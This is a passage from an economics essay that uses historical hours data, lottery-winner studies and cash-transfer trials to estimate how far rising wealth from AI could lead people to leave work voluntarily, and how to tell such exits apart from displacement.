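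Hours may not keep falling as wages rise. Some economists assume that people need a minimum amount of consumption to survive. The very poor then work long hours to reach it, and this pressure fades as people grow richer. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, fitted a model of this kind to poor and rich countries and put the minimum at $892 a year. In a country with an output of $40,000 per person, of which households consume 60%, their model predicts that doubling income would reduce hours by only about 1%. A model in which hours keep falling as wages rise also accounts for the long decline in hours, but it predicts a 13% cut for the next doubling.

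Hours per working-age adult in the United States have shown no downward trend since 1950, which seems to favor the second prediction. But Boppart and Krusell point out that hours per worker kept falling slowly, and that total hours held up because more women took jobs. They also suggest that stagnant pay played a part, because typical workers had little reason to cut back if their wages barely grew. Epstein and Kimball (2021) propose in *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* that jobs have become more pleasant, which may keep people's hours up even if higher pay on its own would lead them to work less.

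### Poor countries, rich countries and high earners

Economists had little comparable data on working hours in poor countries until Bick and colleagues assembled household surveys from 80 countries. They based their main results on the 49 countries with the most comparable measurements and sorted countries by their place in the world income distribution.

| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
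|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours per adult | 28.5 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| Share of adults employed | 75.3% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Weekly hours per worker | 38.4 | 41.1 | 35.0 |
| Weekly hours per adult aged 55 and over | 21.8 | 12.1 | 7.6 |

Adults in poor countries work 50% more hours than adults in rich ones. Much of this gap seems to be due more to workers' own low pay than to other features of their countries, since better-paid workers also tend to work fewer hours than worse-paid workers in the same country. Part of the pattern within countries could be an artifact of how researchers calculate hourly wages. They divide earnings by hours, so anyone who overstates their hours appears to be paid less. When Bick and colleagues used a different measure of hours in the five countries where they had one, the pattern weakened in three and reversed in Peru.

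In the richest countries, the tendency of better-paid people to work fewer hours reverses. American men who earn 10% more per hour work nearly 1% longer on average. In the 1890s, better-paid Americans worked shorter days than lower-paid ones. The relationship between pay and hours had turned positive by 1973 for women and by 1991 for men.

Chandar thinks the likely cause was twentieth-century technology, which raised the pay of highly educated workers. Huberman and Minns cite research by Linda Bell and Richard Freeman, who argue that long hours help people move up the pay scale and that moving up is worth more where pay is more unequal. Boppart and Krusell add that the causation may run from hours to pay, because people who find effort easy may study more, earn more and work longer. In rich countries, generous benefits may also lead low-paid people to work less.

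All of these explanations are compatible with a strong income effect. A surgeon and a cashier differ in much more than their pay, so comparing them does not show what either would do with more money. But the comparison suggests that AI could lengthen the working week of people whose skills it makes more valuable, while others stop working.

### Which people stopped working

Differences in employment account for about three quarters of the gap in hours per adult between poor and rich countries. But employment is slightly higher in the richest third of countries than in the middle third, so the further fall in hours between those groups comes from shorter hours per worker. The difference in hours between the middle and richest thirds is also much larger among older adults, at 4.5 hours a week for those aged 55 and over compared with 0.4 for those under 55.

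A larger and newer database strengthens the case that age is what matters. *Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025) covers 160 countries with 97% of the world's population and finds only a weak relationship between a country's income and its hours per adult. This casts doubt on the steep decline that Bick and colleagues found with 11 countries in their poorest group. Teenagers and people over 60 do work less in richer countries. Between the ages of 20 and 59, men work fewer hours in richer countries but more women have jobs, and in many countries the two changes cancel out.

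The IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), an article based on this research, concludes that working hours fell among the young and the old because governments chose to invest in education and public pensions, not because incomes rose. Once the researchers account for school attendance and pension coverage, national income no longer predicts how much these groups work.

This conclusion is too strong for pensions. A pension is unearned income, so retiring on one can itself be an income effect. If richer countries can afford better pensions and these let people retire, accounting for pensions will make the effect of national income disappear even if income was the original cause. The finding does suggest that growth lets people stop working only if the money reaches them in a form they can live on without a job. Chandar's forecast also requires this.

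American data show the same division by age. Ramey and Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, measured paid work, housework, schooling and leisure over 106 years. People of prime working age did about as much paid work at the end as at the beginning, because women's hours rose as men's fell. People aged 14 to 24 did much less paid work, but most of the time this freed went to school. Leisure per person rose by only four or five hours a week, far less than one would expect from the 39% fall in hours per worker. Even that gain depends on how researchers classify people's time, and an earlier version of the study, Ramey and Francis (2006), found almost no increase in leisure since 1900.

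Past growth gave people shorter working weeks, longer holidays, more schooling and retirement, but it did not lead large numbers of prime-age adults to give up work. Their participation rate in the United States has been roughly flat for 25 years. The rate for prime-age men has drifted down for decades but is still near 90%.

A sudden fall in prime-age employment would break with this pattern, so calling it voluntary would require evidence that something new had made people willing to stop, such as a large flow of dividends or transfers to those who left. Without such payments, displacement would be the more likely explanation, unless illness, caring for relatives or some other change had kept people from working. A fall in employment among people in their sixties, or a gradual shortening of the working week, would fit the pattern much better.

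### How much of the change was choice?

Workers won shorter hours through voting and unions as well as by asking their employers. Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed a series of laws limiting the working week. Huberman and Minns estimate that if Dutch voter turnout in 1880 had been 65%, as in France, instead of 20%, the Dutch working week would have been about two hours shorter, although the estimate is statistically weak. They also find that after 1970, working weeks were shorter where unions were stronger. According to the World Inequality Database, unions and working-class parties played a critical role in the worldwide decline in hours.

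A legal limit on hours may still give people what they want. A factory that runs ten-hour shifts cannot easily let one worker go home after eight, so workers who would trade some pay for free time may need a union or a law to get it. The same law would constrain a colleague who preferred the money. Huberman and Minns think that workers in the United States, Canada and Australia, who moved around a lot, tended to prefer higher earnings to shorter hours. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses the history of New Zealand to dispute their case against government action.

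Taxes on earnings can reduce hours through the substitution effect, without making anyone richer. Gethin and Saez find that prime-age adults work less where labor taxes are higher, both across countries and over time. But the link disappears once they account for rules on working hours and the share of workers in formal jobs, which suggests that regulation matters a lot. Using a separate model in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos attribute the lower hours mainly to income effects and less to taxes.

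Boppart and Krusell respond to all such explanations by arguing that, over a century or more, institutions themselves respond to what people want. Richer voters may demand pensions and holidays for the same reason that richer workers choose shorter hours. That is plausible but hard to test, and it cannot explain why Germans and Americans with broadly similar living standards ended up more than 400 hours a year apart. If taxes and regulations caused part of the decline in hours, the response to higher wages alone is smaller than 13% per doubling. Women's entry into paid work biases the estimate the other way, because it kept hours per person from falling as much as hours per worker. The 13% is best treated as a rough estimate of the combined effect of rising wages and the institutions that came with them.

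### Longer hours in jobs exposed to AI

So far, AI seems to have lengthened the working day in the jobs it affects most. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses one-day time diaries kept by about 124,000 Americans outside the technology industry between 2004 and 2023. The paper measures each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure increased their work by 3.75 hours a week relative to people at the 25th percentile. Over the whole period, the more exposed group worked 2.25 hours a week longer, and about half of that difference remained when the analysis was limited to changes within occupations. The extra work mostly replaced time spent relaxing, socializing and traveling.

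Jiang and colleagues find support for three causes of longer hours. First, AI made an hour of work more productive, and wages were higher in more exposed jobs, which strengthens the substitution effect. Second, AI helped employers monitor their staff. When the pandemic sent people home, hours rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring tools. Third, workers often didn't receive the gains. Hours rose most where employers had more bargaining power in hiring or where competition forced firms to pass their savings on to customers. Workers there gained little income that could have led them to take time off.

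The estimate for the period after ChatGPT's release is large for a technology that had been on the market for about a year. A job's similarity to patents shows whether AI might affect it, not whether the people doing it were using AI. The data also stop in 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. Still, the result matches what the labor-supply model predicts when AI raises the reward for work, or employers' control over work, before it makes workers much richer.

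Jiang and colleagues found no sign that people were working longer because they had taken over dismissed coworkers' tasks. If employers began cutting staff and giving the remaining workers longer hours, employment would fall and those still in work would have less free time. By contrast, past growth shortened the working week and left most prime-age adults in jobs.

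## What lotteries and cash payments say about leaving work

Comparing people who have a lot of unearned income with people who have little does not isolate the income effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Someone with large dividends has usually earned and saved more, and may enjoy work more or be better at it. Following the same people over time does not solve the problem. A stock market boom makes shareholders richer, but it often comes with plentiful jobs and rising pay. Heirs who expect an inheritance may cut back on work years before it arrives.

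A lottery prize avoids most of these difficulties. Chance determines who wins and when, and winning doesn't immediately change the winner's wage, job or tastes. The prize works like the $1,000 gift to the student with the summer job. If winners then work less than similar people who have not won, the difference is an income effect.

### American lottery winners

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used US tax records from 1999 to 2016 to follow 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. Before they won, 79% had a job and their wages averaged $34,541 a year, compared with 80% and $33,005 for all taxpayers of the same ages. The winners were more often single and male.

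Lottery players may differ from people who never buy a ticket, so the study compares each year's winners with people who won in later years. It measures how much winners' earnings changed from two years before the prize, then subtracts the change over the same years among people who had not yet won. Before the prize, the two groups' earnings moved in parallel. In the first full year afterwards, winners' wages fell by $3,572 relative to the later winners, or about 10%, and they fell slightly further over the next four years. The result is almost the same when the comparison group is people who did not win at all.

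Golosov and colleagues divide these changes by the size of the prizes, after tax and per adult in the household, to find the response per dollar. The table gives averages over the five years after a win and groups winners by their income before it.

| | All winners | Lowest-income quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest-income quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winners' employment rate per $100,000 of wealth (percentage points) | −3.7 | −5.2 | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.3 |
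| Change in yearly labor earnings per $100 of wealth | −$2.34 | −$1.33 | −$2.27 | −$2.65 | −$3.13 |
| Marginal propensity to earn | −0.52 | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.59 | −0.67 |

Low-income lottery winners are the most likely to stop working, but they give up less in earnings because their jobs paid less. High-income winners more often keep working but earn less than before. Across the whole sample, people leaving work account for about 40% of the fall in labor earnings.

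The last row of the table requires one more step. Winners do not spend a prize in a single year, so Golosov and colleagues convert it into a yearly income by assuming that the winner spreads it evenly up to the age of 80 and earns interest on the rest. With a prize *L*, an interest rate *r* and *n* years to cover, the yearly income is

*L* × [*r*/(1 + *r*)] / [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)].

At the study's 2.5% interest rate, $100,000 won at age 44 is worth about $4,100 a year. On average, each extra dollar of this yearly income reduces the winner's labor earnings by 52 cents and taxes on those earnings by 11 cents, which leaves about 58 cents for extra spending. A second method, which uses winners' reported investment income to infer how fast they use up their wealth, gives nearly the same results.

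Larger prizes reduce earnings by much less per dollar won. Winners of $30,000 to $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 of wealth, while winners of more than $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. Golosov and colleagues explain that earnings cannot fall below zero, so a bigger prize has no further effect on the earnings of someone who has already quit.

That accounts for the small response to very large prizes, but the response to small ones is surprisingly big. The median winner gained $43,600, worth about $1,900 a year for life. If yearly earnings fall by $5.50 for every $100 won, that winner would earn about $2,400 a year less, more than the prize adds to yearly income. People may spend modest windfalls within a few years instead of over a lifetime, or part of the drop in earnings may have another cause.

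Lottery winners close to retirement respond more than average. Among those aged 62 to 64, each $100,000 won raised the share who left work for at least two years by about 5 percentage points. This fits the historical pattern, in which older people took much of the extra leisure.

### Why Swedish winners cut back less

Swedish data allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can find players who had the same chance of winning each prize. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, covers about 200,000 players aged 21 to 64 in three lotteries. It compares, for example, subscribers to a monthly draw with others who held the same number of tickets, and contestants who drew scratch tickets on a television show with others who drew from the same list of prizes.

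A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, lowered the share of winners with more than minimal earnings by 2.0 percentage points. This is about 1.4 points per $100,000, compared with 3.7 in the United States. It also reduced winners' yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Most of the reduction came from winners working less. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, while their monthly wage, adjusted to full-time hours, fell by only 0.6%.

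The study also gives some support for using lotteries to predict the effects of an AI dividend, which people would probably receive in installments. Contestants on the television show who won a monthly income lasting 10 to 50 years reduced their earnings by about as much as people who won a lump sum of the same value.

Differences in measurement account for about half of the gap between the two studies' estimates. Cesarini and colleagues put the marginal propensity to earn at −0.14 for a young Swedish winner, which led some economists to treat income effects as negligible. That figure covers the winner's own earnings after tax, whereas the American figure of −0.52 covers the whole household's earnings before tax. When Golosov and colleagues recalculated the Swedish figure using the American measure, they got −0.33.

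The choice of measure also explains a much-quoted estimate from Massachusetts. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote found in 2001 that lottery winners there reduced their earnings by 11 cents for each dollar of yearly prize money. They counted prizes before tax, included only the winner's own earnings, and used an interest rate of 10%. With the same choices, the newer tax data give 13 cents.

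Measured the same way, the Swedish response is still nearly 40% smaller than the American one, and Dutch results are close to Sweden's. High taxes do not explain the gap, because they should lead Swedes to give up more pre-tax pay than Americans. A Swede who gives up 100 kronor of pay loses much less than 100 kronor in spending money.

Pensions probably explain part of the difference. Sweden's system steers most people into retiring at 65, and Cesarini and colleagues found no clear effect of winning the lottery on retirement. The rest has no established cause. Golosov and colleagues advise against using one country's estimate to predict behavior in another, and their advice also applies to judging a fall in employment.

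### What winners do instead of quitting

Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that between 85% and 89% of winners kept working across several American and Swedish studies. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. The American winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

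The tax records are consistent with this. The average prize in the American data was $181,200. If employment falls by 3.7 percentage points per $100,000, a prize of that size would lower winners' employment rate from 79% to about 72%, so roughly one employed winner in twelve would stop working because of it. The studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed count everyone who stopped, including people who would have left work anyway, and some of the prizes were far larger.

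Many winners use the money to make their working lives easier. According to Chan and colleagues, many Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others shortened their hours. People were more likely to stay if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding. Golosov and colleagues found that, among Americans who remained employed, an extra $10,000 a year of unearned income made a move to a lower-paying employer 2.2 percentage points more likely and a move to a better-paying one 2.1 points less likely. These winners probably accepted lower pay in exchange for better working conditions.

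These findings suggest a way to check any claim that people are leaving work because they have grown richer. If so, many people who still have jobs should also be working shorter hours, taking more leave and choosing easier jobs. If employment fell steeply while people with jobs worked as long as before, an income effect would be a doubtful explanation.

### Regular cash payments

Lottery winners chose to gamble and usually receive their money all at once. Governments and researchers have also tested the effects of regular payments that people receive without gambling.

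Between 1968 and 1982, the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax, which guarantees a household a minimum income and pays it less as it earns more. If the guarantee is $10,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a household that earns $12,000 receives $4,000 and keeps only half of any raise. Researchers randomly assigned some families to such plans and compared them with families that received no payments. The economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments in 1985 and found that, on average, husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and women heading households alone by about three, and young people by about four.

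These reductions are modest, and they probably overstate the income effect. The payments made families richer, but they also shrank as earnings rose. This lowered the reward for an extra hour of work, so a substitution effect also reduced work, and it gave participants a reason to underreport their earnings.

Alaska's dividend does not have this problem, because people receive the same amount whatever they earn. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of the returns on its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people employed and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time.

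The American lottery estimate implies that a payment of $1,500 a year for life, worth about $34,000, would reduce employment by only about 1.2 percentage points. Comparing one state with others could easily miss a change that small. Jones and Marinescu also suggest that residents spent their dividends locally, which led businesses to hire more people and may have offset the income effect. A few lottery winners scattered across the country would not have raised demand for labor like this.

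The largest recent American trial tested unconditional monthly payments to people on low incomes. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 1,000 people in two states to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month, as they report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. Pathways to Work, a US government service that reviews employment research, gives the study's design its high rating and reports that 58% of participants had a job at the start. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Research grants, including some from US public agencies, paid for the design and analysis.

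Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients' income, not counting the payments, fell by about $2,000 a year compared with the control group. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so their other income fell by about 18 cents for each extra dollar. The researchers estimated that labor force participation fell by 2.0 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 3.9 in a later revision. They call this a moderate effect and found no sign that other productive activities made up for it. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

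Because the payments lasted only three years, they were worth far less than a permanent income of the same size. A lottery prize equal to the total extra money, $34,200, would lower employment by about 1.8 percentage points at the rate for low-income winners. If small windfalls have a larger effect per dollar, as they seem to in the American lottery data, it would lower employment by about 4 points. The trial's results lie between these two predictions, which is some reason to think the lottery estimates also apply to people who did not choose to gamble.

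### A ceiling on chosen exits

These estimates make it possible to calculate roughly how far employment could fall because people had become richer. The calculation multiplies the gain in wealth per adult by the response per dollar. If every adult gained $20,000 in wealth after tax, the average American estimate implies that employment would fall by

($20,000 / $100,000) × 3.7 = 0.7 percentage points.

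In a city with a million adults, about 7,000 people would stop working. This figure can serve as an upper limit on how many people would leave work by choice. If employment fell by much more, something other than choice would have to explain the rest.

The estimate's statistical margin of error is tiny, at about 0.03 points either way. The choice of estimate matters far more.

| Estimate used | Fall in employment per $100,000 of wealth (percentage points) | Fall after a gain of $20,000 (percentage points) |
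|---|---|---|
| Sweden, average | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| United States, highest-income quarter | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| United States, average | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| United States, lowest-income quarter | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| United States, adjusted for small prizes | 8.7 | 1.7 |

The last row adjusts for the small size of a $20,000 windfall compared with the prizes in the American data, which were about nine times larger on average. Winners of smaller prizes cut their earnings by about 2.4 times as much per dollar as winners in general, and the row applies the same ratio to employment. That may exaggerate the effect, because small winners could have cut their hours more and quit less. A cautious analyst should still use 1.7 points as the ceiling for an American gain of this size, with 0.7 as the central prediction.

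Suppose employment falls by three points in a country where wealth has risen by $20,000 per adult. Even the cautious ceiling leaves 1.3 points unexplained. Displacement could be the cause, but so could an aging population, illness or longer schooling, so the calculation alone cannot show that AI destroyed the jobs. A fall of half a point would be within the ceiling, but it would not prove that anyone had chosen to leave, because employers could have cut that many jobs while people who had gained wealth stayed at work. The ceiling is also based on everyone gaining equally, and it would change if most of the money went to people who are already rich.

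A yearly payment for life lowers employment far more than a single payment of the same amount, because it adds much more to a person's wealth. A dividend of $20,000 every year for life is worth about $450,000 to an average American winner. At 3.7 points per $100,000, it would lower employment by more than 16 points. This is probably too high, since large prizes have smaller effects per dollar. If employment responded as weakly as the earnings of people who won over $1 million, it would fall by about 7 points. Chandar's forecast of a large voluntary withdrawal is therefore plausible if most people receive an income of this size for life from AI, but not if AI only adds a few tens of thousands of dollars to their savings.

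### How AI would differ from a lottery

A lottery win doesn't change wages, prices, social norms or other people's work. AI could change all of them, which would make the ceiling drawn from lottery studies too high in some respects and too low in others.

The ceiling is too high if AI raises wages as well as wealth, because higher pay will keep some people in jobs they would have left after a lottery win. It is also too high if so many people quit that employers have to raise pay to attract replacements, which doesn't happen when a single lottery winner quits.

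Falling wages have the opposite effect and make the ceiling too low, because a given gain in wealth leads more people to quit when wages have fallen close to the least they would accept. The woman in the earlier example, with $1,000 a month of unearned income and a $3,000 job, would need more than $2,000 of extra unearned income to quit. If AI had already cut her pay to $1,200, any dividend above $200 would be enough, though a dividend just over $200 would not make up for the $1,800 pay cut.

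The source of the money also matters, because a state could fund a dividend by taxing wages, which would reduce the reward for work. In a 2021 version of their paper, Golosov and colleagues estimated that each dollar of a universal basic income would lower total earnings by at least 52 cents, before counting the effect of the taxes needed to fund it. With that effect included, the reduction would be nearly a dollar if earnings fell by 0.3% for every 1% cut in take-home wages. The ceiling is therefore too low for a dividend funded by wage taxes, though not for one funded by returns on publicly owned shares.

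Cheaper goods would make people richer without adding to their bank accounts, so a ceiling based only on dollars would be too low. This error is smaller than it looks, because lower prices also raise real wages, and the historical record suggests that people work only slightly less when real wages rise. Better or cheaper entertainment would also make the ceiling too low, because it would make free time more attractive. If people used their new wealth to bid up housing prices, their dollars would buy less, and the ceiling would be too high.

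Lottery winners also live among people who still work. Their friends are busy on weekdays, and neighbors may disapprove of a healthy 40-year-old who doesn't have a job. If many people could afford to stop working at once, they would have more company in their free time and the disapproval would probably fade, so more people would leave than lottery data predict. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that such norms are powerful: unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. The researchers expect the norm that people should work to persist in the short term, especially if some people lose their jobs while others keep them.

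Comparisons with other people can also keep them at work. A $100,000 prize makes a lottery winner richer than before relative to colleagues and neighbors, which an equal gain for everyone would not do. After a general gain, people who want a better house or school than others have would therefore feel less rich than a lottery winner and be less likely to quit. This makes the ceiling too high, as does uncertainty about the gain. A prize is cash, whereas a rise in AI share prices may reverse, so a cautious person might wait several years before giving up a job.

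No study has measured the combined effect of these biases. Norms and habits usually change slowly, so the social effects that could make the response larger than the lottery estimates should matter little in the first year or two but could matter a great deal over a generation. The ceiling is therefore more reliable for judging a sudden fall in employment than a gradual one, as long as the analyst also checks whether wages have fallen.

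## Checking whether the people who leave are the people who gained

The ceiling from lottery studies assumes that every adult gains the same amount, but the gains from AI may go to a small group while other people stop working. A fall in employment can reflect chosen leisure only to the extent that the people who left work, or their households, have received income they can expect to last. Anyone who left without such income had another reason, such as a layoff, a pay cut, illness or a relative who needed care.

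Average income cannot show whether the people who left work are the people who gained. Imagine a town of 100 households, each living on one $50,000 salary, in which ten households own all the shares. AI adds $1.5 million a year to profits and eliminates 20 jobs, none of them held by shareholders. Average income rises by 10% to $55,000, and employment falls by a fifth. The 20 people who left work each lost $50,000 a year, while the shareholders who gained all kept working. Average income and employment could have changed by the same amounts if people had grown richer and chosen to work less.

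Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar split in a model of the whole economy. Some workers in the model, such as translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do. Firms won't pay them more than the equivalent AI costs, so their wages fall as AI becomes cheaper, even while total output grows. Engineers who build AI see their pay rise faster than output. The model assumes that everybody keeps working at whatever wage they can get. In practice, wages for some of the workers who compete with AI would fall below their reservation wage, and they would stop working because they had become poorer, even as the economy grew.

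Average pay can also mislead. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a human as long as any of them needs one. In the paper's main case, automation reduces total labor income and the number of jobs by the same proportion, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not fall. It can even rise if AI makes those workers more productive. To find out whether wages fell, an analyst should therefore look at the pay of people with the same skills as those who left, not of everyone who still has a job.

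### Sorting workers into four groups

The check groups everyone who had a job before the gains arrived according to whether they left work and how their household's resources changed.

| | Household resources rose | Household resources fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Left work** | May have chosen leisure, or may have lost a job while also gaining wealth | Did not leave because of an income effect |
| **Stayed in work** | Gained and kept working, perhaps for shorter hours | Took a loss that the employment rate does not reflect |

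The number of people in the top left cell is an upper limit on how many exits the gains could explain. But people leave jobs every year for ordinary reasons, so the useful figure is the increase in exits over earlier years.

Suppose a country has a million workers, and 100,000 of them live in households that gained. The share leaving work each year rises from 4% to 8% among the gainers, and from 4% to 4.5% among everyone else. The increase is eight times as large among the gainers, which is good evidence of an income effect. But the gainers account for only 4,000 of the 8,500 extra exits, so more than half of the extra exits must have another explanation.

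This check should count a person's resources as the money he receives whether or not he works, plus what he could earn if he did. Comparing the household's total income before and after the exit gives the wrong answer. Suppose a man quits a $50,000 job after he starts receiving $30,000 a year in dividends. His income is $20,000 lower than before, but his resources are $30,000 higher, because he chose to quit and could have kept both the job and the dividends.

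The check is strict because it counts potential pay in full. For the woman in the earlier example, whose pay fell from $3,000 a month to $900, an extra $1,000 of unearned income made up for the loss because she no longer had to work. The table would still show her resources falling. Close cases like hers need a proper estimate of welfare.

Filling in the table requires records that follow the same households over time. The tax records that Golosov and colleagues used to study lottery winners come close, since they cover wages, investment income and spouses. But tax returns omit gains on shares that the owner hasn't sold and most growth inside retirement accounts. A 60-year-old who retired because her retirement account had doubled would appear in these records to have gained nothing.

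The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances measures wealth directly, but it takes place every three years and normally interviews new families each time, so it cannot show who gained wealth and then left work.

Spending data from bank and card records can help show whether the people who leave work are the people who gained. People who retire on a gain they expect to last usually keep spending about as much as before, while people who have lost their income tend to cut back. However, some displaced workers keep up their spending for a while by drawing on savings.

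### Who owns shares and other wealth

An analyst without linked records can still check whether the groups leaving work own much capital. In the United States, most groups own little. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026 on shares and mutual funds held outside pensions and retirement accounts. The richest tenth of households own 88% of these assets, the next 40% own 11%, and the poorer half own 0.6%. Including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share to about 82%.

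Ownership is also very unequal within the top tenth. According to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, the richest 1% held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. A companion series shows that the next 9% held $20.9 trillion. The top 1% therefore own about half of all the corporate equities and mutual fund shares that households hold.

Other kinds of wealth are somewhat less concentrated. Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the top 1% hold 32.5% of all household wealth, the highest share since records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3%.

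Wealth also rises steeply with age. According to SmartAsset's breakdown of Federal Reserve data, people aged 55 to 69 own 41.6% of household wealth, those 70 and over own 31.7%, and those aged 40 to 54 own 20%. Everyone younger owns less than 7%.

The wealth gap between old and young has recently widened on one measure. Families headed by someone aged 75 or older had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. That was 37% more than three years earlier, while the median for the youngest families fell by 23%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). The New York Fed finds especially fast growth among people under 40, but it compares 2025 with 2019 and uses wealth per household instead of the median. Either way, their share of wealth remains small because they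 started with so little.

If rising share prices are leading Americans to stop working, most of the people leaving should be over 55 and well-off, although many of the biggest shareholders have already retired and so won't be among them. If many renters in their twenties were leaving work, that would need a different explanation.

Wealth and income can also move in opposite directions, so the check needs data on both. The median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that incomes fell toward the top of the distribution over the same period. Mean family income dropped by 6% after inflation, while median income rose by 7%. One likely reason for the mismatch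 is that a rising share price adds to wealth at once but to income only when the owner sells.

Such gains may not last. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Households that retire on gains from the AI rally would be badly exposed if it reversed.

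### What happens when the rich receive the gains

We can use these ownership figures to redo the earlier calculation, in which a gain of $20,000 per adult lowered employment by 0.7 percentage points. If the richest tenth received the whole gain, each of them would gain $200,000. The lottery estimate for high-income winners is a fall of 2.3 points per $100,000, so the employment rate of the richest tenth would fall by 4.6 points. They are a tenth of adults, so total employment would fall by only about 0.5 points.

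| Who receives the gain | Gain per adult, richest tenth | Gain per adult, next 40% | Gain per adult, bottom half | Fall in total employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 0.7 |
| Only the richest tenth | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | 0.5 |
| Households in proportion to the shares they own | $176,000 | $5,500 | $240 | 0.5 |

The last row uses ownership figures from the second quarter of 2026 and the average and low-income lottery estimates for the two poorer groups. It treats wealth groups as income groups, which is only roughly right.

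Even 0.5 points is probably too high. About half the money in the last row would go to the top 1%, who would receive around $1 million each. If they responded as weakly per dollar as people who win more than $1 million in a lottery, the total fall would be about 0.35 points.

Concentrating the gain therefore lowers the upper limit on voluntary withdrawal, but the total is still a weak test because official surveys might struggle to distinguish 0.35 points from 0.7. Concentration has a much larger effect on who leaves. If everyone gained the same amount, people at every level of wealth would stop working, and the poor would be the most likely to. If the gain followed share ownership, about four fifths of the leavers in the last row would come from the richest tenth. That figure would still be about two thirds if people responded more strongly to small windfalls, as they did in the lottery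 data.

An analyst who finds that employment has fallen by half a percentage point should therefore check who left work before calling the fall voluntary. The fall was not voluntary if most of those who left came from the bottom half, whose members gained an average of $240.

### Will AI spread ownership or concentrate it?

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become far more unequal if AI and robots can eventually do all work. They argue that inequality from growing fortunes used to correct itself. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. If robots can use the hammers too, returns no longer have to fall, and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

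Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

But housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes little to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded shares is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might reach 0.95, compared with a highest recorded national figure of 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. It could keep rising, since rich people save more and can invest in private companies closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen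 from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

Whether a household can afford to stop working depends on how much it owns, not on its share of total wealth. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) therefore reach a much happier conclusion in *Life after work*, also assuming full automation. They think the world would become so rich that even a small amount of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. They have an interest in this conclusion because their company, Mechanize, aims to bring that future about as soon as possible, but the logic is sound for people who own some capital.

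*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that the share of American families with any stock, including through funds and retirement accounts, fell from 58% to 56% between 2022 and 2025. Only 19% own individual shares, and their median holding is $30,000. If that holding grew tenfold and paid 4% a year, it would bring in $12,000 a year, less than most people need to live on. If it grew a hundredfold, it would bring in $120,000. The 44% of families who own no stock would not benefit from such growth unless they had other assets that also rose in value. Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital could be "out of luck" and rely on government transfers to protect them.

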